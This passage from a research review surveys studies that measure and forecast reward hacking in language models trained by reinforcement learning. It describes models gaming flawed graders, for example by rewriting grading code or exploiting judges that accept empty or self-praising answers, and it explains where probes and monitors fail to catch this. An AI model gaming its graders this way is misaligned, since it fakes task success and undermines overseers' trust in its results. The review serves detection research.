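Concern about sudden reward hacking predates these experiments. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. They compared the flawed reward with the true objective as they enlarged the networks, usually by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

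Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a drop in the true objective, and four of those drops were sudden. In one traffic task, small networks slowed the other cars slightly to let a car merge onto the highway. Larger networks kept the car from merging. This raised the average speed, which the reward measured, but lengthened the average commute. Pan and colleagues wrote that such shifts come with "little prior warning" and that extrapolating visible trends would miss some of them.

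These jumps occurred between separately trained networks, so they do not show that hacking appeared suddenly within any one run. Slow growth within each run could produce the same pattern. In the toy model, suppose the hack rate starts at 0.1% and training stops after 1,000 units of time. A network that learns 10% more slowly than the reference then ends with a hack rate of about 1%, while one that learns 5% faster ends at about 97%. A small difference in learning speed, which might come from network size, can determine whether the steep part of the curve falls before or after the end of training. Checking this for the networks in Pan and colleagues would require measuring the hack rate during each run. It is also possible that only the larger networks could carry out the exploit at all.

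### How this growth compares with grokking

In the main addition run, weight decay drove the growth of the Fourier circuit by favouring it over memorized answers. In reinforcement learning, an exploit grows because training rewards the model for producing it, which makes the model produce it more often. This feedback doesn't require weight decay or a memorizing solution, and it is strongest when the exploit is neither very rare nor nearly universal.

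In grokking, memorized answers and the threshold in accuracy hide the circuit's early growth. A rare exploit, by contrast, has its full effect on the attempts that contain it, and is hard to see only because there are few of them. However, a developer who tests only the model's single most likely answer adds a threshold much like the one in grokking, and could miss an exploit that appears in 20% of attempts.

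An exploit's early stage therefore usually shows in the model's outputs, if someone can recognize it and looks at enough attempts. With 256 attempts per step, as in Wu and Tang's runs, an exploit with a probability of 0.1% appears about once every four steps. Over 100 steps, a developer would expect to find about 26 examples at 0.1% and about 51 at 0.2%, so even the first doubling is detectable. In the main addition run, by contrast, more test questions would not have revealed the circuit.

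Until an attempt contains the exploit, there is no such evidence. The model might still be learning things that make it more likely to find the exploit, such as what the grader accepts. This build-up would be hidden inside the model, as it is in grokking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies this earlier stage, including a model's learned ability to predict whether a flawed grader will accept an answer.

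## What early signs of reward hacking have been measured, and how well do they predict it?

A rare exploit usually appears in a few of the model's attempts before it becomes dominant, so any other early sign of reward hacking is useful only if it gives more warning than counting those attempts. Lead times also depend on how researchers define the start of hacking. *SimHack* defines it as a hack rate of 50%, so a signal that comes before that point may still come after hundreds of hacks.

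### Asking the model about finished solutions

Beigi and colleagues looked for abilities that a model acquires before it hacks often. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 14 billion weights, on competitive programming problems with GRPO. The training grader ran an incomplete set of tests and had three loopholes. A second grader ran the complete tests but had no influence on training. An attempt counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the training grader's tests and fewer than 10% of the complete ones.

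At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same tasks with finished solutions, some of which were hacks. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass without solving the task. Two other AI models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and human reviewers agreed with about 92% of the scores they checked.

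| What the model became able to do | Step, from its answers | Step, from its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predict whether the grader will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explain the loophole | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking, which the team defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began near step 164, but some hacking started earlier. In one example, the model was already submitting an exploit at step 40 and treated it as a correct solution in its reasoning. By step 140, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the exploit did not solve the task.

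The team combined the three abilities into one score, the share of the fixed hacks on which the model's answers to all three questions earned at least 4 points. The score passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. To test whether the score helps predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate predicts, they grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low, 18% if intermediate and 37% if high.

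Reading the model's reasoning during training gave less information than the questions did. About a third of the loophole explanations that the questions drew out did not appear in that reasoning.

The last column of the table comes from activations, the numbers a network calculates internally as it processes an input. For each ability, the researchers took the average activations on examples where the model's answers scored high and subtracted the average where they scored low. This gives a direction, and activations further along it are a stronger sign of the ability. On new examples, the directions separated high from low scores with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen high-scoring example ranks above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5.

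The activations seem to give the earliest warning, but the team calculated the directions at step 200, after hacking had taken over, so nobody could have used them at step 22. Restricted loss has the same problem in the addition network. The questions avoid this problem, although someone still has to know the loopholes to assemble the fixed hacks.

Deleting the three directions from the model's activations cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than deleting random directions did. Coding accuracy without a flawed grader barely changed, at 59% compared with 61%. But the deletion also produced more ordinary failures and fewer honest solutions that pass the flawed grader but only some of the complete tests. The directions therefore contribute to hacking but also affect other behaviour that depends on the grader.

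### What happened when the reward changed

Near step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, the team copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. With the complete tests as the reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the combined score stayed at about 73%. After 80 steps with the complete tests, the team brought back the flawed grader, and the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

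In other copies, with two of the three loopholes closed, hacking moved to the one still open. The model's explanations of that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before the model used it more often. With random rewards, the combined score fell back to about 15%.

Beigi and colleagues connect the fast return to the score that survived honest training. A simpler explanation, based on the growth equation, is that hacking restarted from 3% rather than near zero. If the equation's speed is set so that hacking grows from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, a model that starts at 0.4% takes 164 steps to reach 25%. Both waits are therefore compatible with ordinary growth under the same speed setting.

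The same calculation weakens the forecast for checkpoints with hack rates below 5%. At that speed, a hack rate of 2% grows to about 5% in 20 steps, while a rate of 3.6% grows to about 38%. A small difference in current hacking within this group could therefore produce nearly the whole contrast between low and high scores. In the run that starts at 0.4%, the hack rate passes 1% near step 98, before the combined score passed its threshold.

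One result suggests that the score carries some information that the hack rate does not. Checkpoints with a hack rate of 15–30% and a low score had a hack rate of only 25% after 20 more steps, whereas the growth equation predicts a steep rise.

The score measures an ability that a model can have without using. It stayed high even when honest rewards kept the hack rate at 3%. Among the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had the highest score, 82%, but a lower hack rate than the other instruction-tuned models. A developer who used the score as an alarm would get false alarms of this kind.

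### Estimating exploits that are too rare to count

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that counting fails when an exploit is very rare, because an event with probability μ occurs only about once in 1/μ ordinary attempts. Importance sampling makes the exploit more common, then corrects the estimate for this change.

In *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026), EleutherAI started a model's reasoning with words that lead towards an exploit and let the model continue. The estimate is the average, over all attempts, of

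(1 if the attempt is an exploit, 0 if not) × p/q,

where p is the probability that the model would have written the opening words itself, and q is the probability that the source of the words would produce them.

If a model uses a certain opening once in 100,000 attempts and exploits the grader in 20% of those, the exploit rate is 2 in a million. This rate can be estimated from far fewer attempts by drawing openings from a source that uses this one half the time and an ordinary opening otherwise. In 1,000 attempts, about 500 begin with the special opening and about 100 of those end in an exploit. Each exploit is weighted by 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and dividing the total weight by 1,000 attempts gives an estimate of 2 in a million. Direct counting would take about 500,000 attempts to find one exploit.

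The method fails if the model also exploits the grader in ways that the source rarely reproduces. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary openings accidentally leads to an exploit, the true rate rises to about 102 in a million. The 500 ordinary attempts have only a 5% chance of including such an accident. The estimate is therefore right on average, but it will usually be far too low, at 2 in a million, and about 5% of the time it will be about 20 times too high.

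EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b, a 20-billion-weight model, by supervised fine-tuning on 14 types of coding exploit, then measured how often it used 10 other types on problems that included a hint about the loophole. EleutherAI obtained its openings from a copy of the model, which it fine-tuned on exploits with the reasoning left out. The copy's reasoning then tended towards exploits while still resembling the original model's.

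| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The estimates at the first three checkpoints are too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and the late ones exceed 100%, which is impossible for a rate. They therefore cannot be used to certify that a training run is safe.

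EleutherAI found accidents similar to those in the example above. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7%. Most early exploits looked accidental, and openings that steer the model towards deliberate cheating miss them. Beigi and colleagues give a similar example, in which the model mistook an exploit for a correct solution.

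The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. The AUC was 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the next. When EleutherAI instead used openings from another language model, which it had asked for reasoning that leads to the exploit, the AUC was only 0.27 and 0.52.

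This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Of the 10 cases in which the exploit did not emerge, 8 came from models trained on other material. Only 2 came from the model trained on exploits, and a developer would need to distinguish cases like these from ones in which the exploit does emerge. The training was also supervised, so the model learned from ready-made exploits instead of having to find them. EleutherAI chose supervised training partly because it gave a more predictable learning curve.

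*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, with no separate source of openings. It uses the model's activations to repeatedly shift sampling toward the partial answers that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. This might catch more of the exploits that EleutherAI's openings missed, but there may be little sign of an accidental exploit until the model has nearly finished writing it.

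### Forecasting the exploit before training

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies how a model exploits weaknesses in another language model that judges its answers. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, such as meaningless symbols or a bare assurance that the answer is correct. To find out which of 14 such patterns the trained model would exploit first, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, on maths problems by GRPO, with the judge's verdict as the only reward.

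Their forecast uses a quantity they call exposure, the number of rewarded answers of each pattern to expect per training step:

exposure = 256 × (share of the model's answers that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts),

where 256 is the number of answers per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that appears in 4% and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, so the model should exploit it first.

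Exploitation rose sharply in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit pattern to rise had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. Of two related judges tested on hard problems, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted certain empty patterns far more often.

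Exposure also predicted when the first pattern would take off, at a step roughly proportional to 1/exposure. The growth equation gives the same relationship, with a wait of about 1/(kp₀), if k is proportional to the judge's acceptance rate. For ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions in advance. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in nine, and in all nine that pattern took off within the predicted window.

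In these runs, the researchers also tested the cause by directly changing the factors that make up exposure. They raised the starting frequency of chosen patterns by mixing them into earlier fine-tuning data, and in four runs they used a rule to reject one pattern. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which pattern won, but when they blocked a previous winner, a different pattern took over.

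The main weakness is that runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model showed any of the 14 patterns. The model was also small. The forecast covers only the first exploit, and in three of four runs designed to separate frequency from acceptance, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often had replaced the initial winner by step 300.

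*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents a different forecast. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on scores from a judge that followed written criteria. In each run, they gave the judge one extra preference, such as favoring answers that praise themselves. They dated the onset of reward hacking to the point when the judge's score had diverged from an unbiased score and the preferred feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

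The signal is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a successful answer has the preferred feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If the ratio is above 1, the feature tends to accompany successful answers, and training on the real task strengthens it as a side effect.

| Judge's extra preference | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
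| Self-praise | Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Polite closing tone | Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Hacking came later when the ratio was lower, except in the last row. But there were only six runs, and the ratio leaves out how often the model produces the feature, which mattered greatly in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The onset is also less exact than the table suggests. For the fixed format, it ranged from step 301 to step 443 across the 12 threshold combinations the researchers tried.

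### When the output already shows the hack

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, are a popular candidate for early warning, but they add little when the output itself reveals the hack. Suppose a model can exploit a grader by copying a number from the prompt that the grader wrongly accepts. A probe may separate these answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but a short program that compares each answer with the number in the prompt does it perfectly and uses almost no compute. A probe would be more useful for an exploit disguised as honest work, but a small model may never discover one when an obvious exploit or an honest solution is easier to find.

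Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and calculated a direction from the model's activations on them. This direction separated hacks from other attempts at programming problems with an AUC of 0.97. Unlike Beigi and colleagues' directions, it was available before reinforcement learning began, and training barely changed it (the cosine similarity was at least 0.99). But the average score along it rose at the same time as the hack rate rather than before it. The hacks also rewrote the grading code, so anyone could recognize them from the text.

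Some monitors look for signs of reward hacking before a model finishes an answer, rather than early in training. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on datasets with 0% to 100% reward-hacking examples. Their monitor reads activations while the model writes an answer. In Llama, the signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning, and in Qwen near the end. Such a monitor could stop a bad answer partway through, but the experiment did not test whether the signal appears in training before the hacks do.

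### Are these signals progress measures?

The table checks each signal against the three conditions in Nanda and colleagues' stricter standard.

| Signal | Before hacking? | Smoother than the hack rate? | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about fixed solutions (Beigi and colleagues) | About 40 steps before a 25% rate, but after some hacks | Not clearly | Partial, from deleting related directions |
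| Trend in estimated rates (EleutherAI) | Yes | No, the estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 | None |
| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | Yes, before training | Does not apply to a single forecast | Good, for the first exploit |
| Odds ratio (rubric-based training) | 8 to 418 steps | Does not apply to a single forecast | None |
| Shortcut direction (Wu and Tang) | No | No | Partial, because penalizing high scores reduced hacking |

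None of these early signs meets the whole standard. The combined score of Beigi and colleagues comes closest among the signals available during training. Exposure has better causal support, but it is a property of the starting model and the judge, much like the starting strength of a frequency in the addition network. It helps predict which exploit will win but doesn't track that exploit's progress.

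Under Barak and colleagues' looser definition, the hack rate itself qualifies. According to the growth equation, a plot of the average number of attempts per exploit should follow a nearly straight line as it approaches the jump. No study in the table compares its signal with this simple alternative, which doesn't require access to the model's activations but does require at least a few hacks and someone who can recognize them.

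### Exploits that nobody has listed

Most of these signals depend on knowing which hacks to look for. Beigi and colleagues needed examples of hacks for their questions, EleutherAI needed them to make its openings, and Lyu and colleagues used detectors for 14 known patterns. If the model finds a different pattern, the forecast won't account for it.

Some evidence suggests that a signal can carry over to new exploits. When Beigi and colleagues tested their activation directions on a held-out family of exploits, the AUC was still 0.81 to 0.86. EleutherAI's predictions also concerned exploit types absent from the fine-tuning data. But in both cases the new exploits closely resembled the old ones, since all attacked the grading of programming problems.

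Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tested the judge by rewriting answers to change either the format or the content while keeping the other the same. If a score depends mostly on format, the model is probably exploiting the judge. Combined with a check on whether the judge still agreed with human raters, this test gave a median warning of 3 checkpoints, out of 10 per run. The warning is counted back from when people noticed a decline in quality, and hacking could have begun much earlier. The method scored 0.73 on F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a probe scored 0.65. The method requires no list of specific exploits, but someone has to guess which features of an answer a model might exploit.

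Wang et al. (2026), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how much reward a model can expect after only part of its reasoning. Shortcuts take little work, so a model that earns a high reward from a small fraction of its reasoning is probably not solving the problem. They report that the method found unknown loopholes during training. It would be less likely to catch an exploit that takes as much reasoning as an honest solution.

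An AI agent can also find an exploit in training logs without being told what to look for. In the rubric-based study, an agent compared early and late answers without knowing the judge's extra preference. In the six runs with hacking, its best version dated the onset to within 20 steps of the reference on average. Two monitors that read each answer's reasoning separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, probably because a gradual change in style is hard to see in a single answer. The agent used logs from runs in which the exploit had already spread, so its dates show when the exploit took hold but don't measure how much warning it would have given during training.
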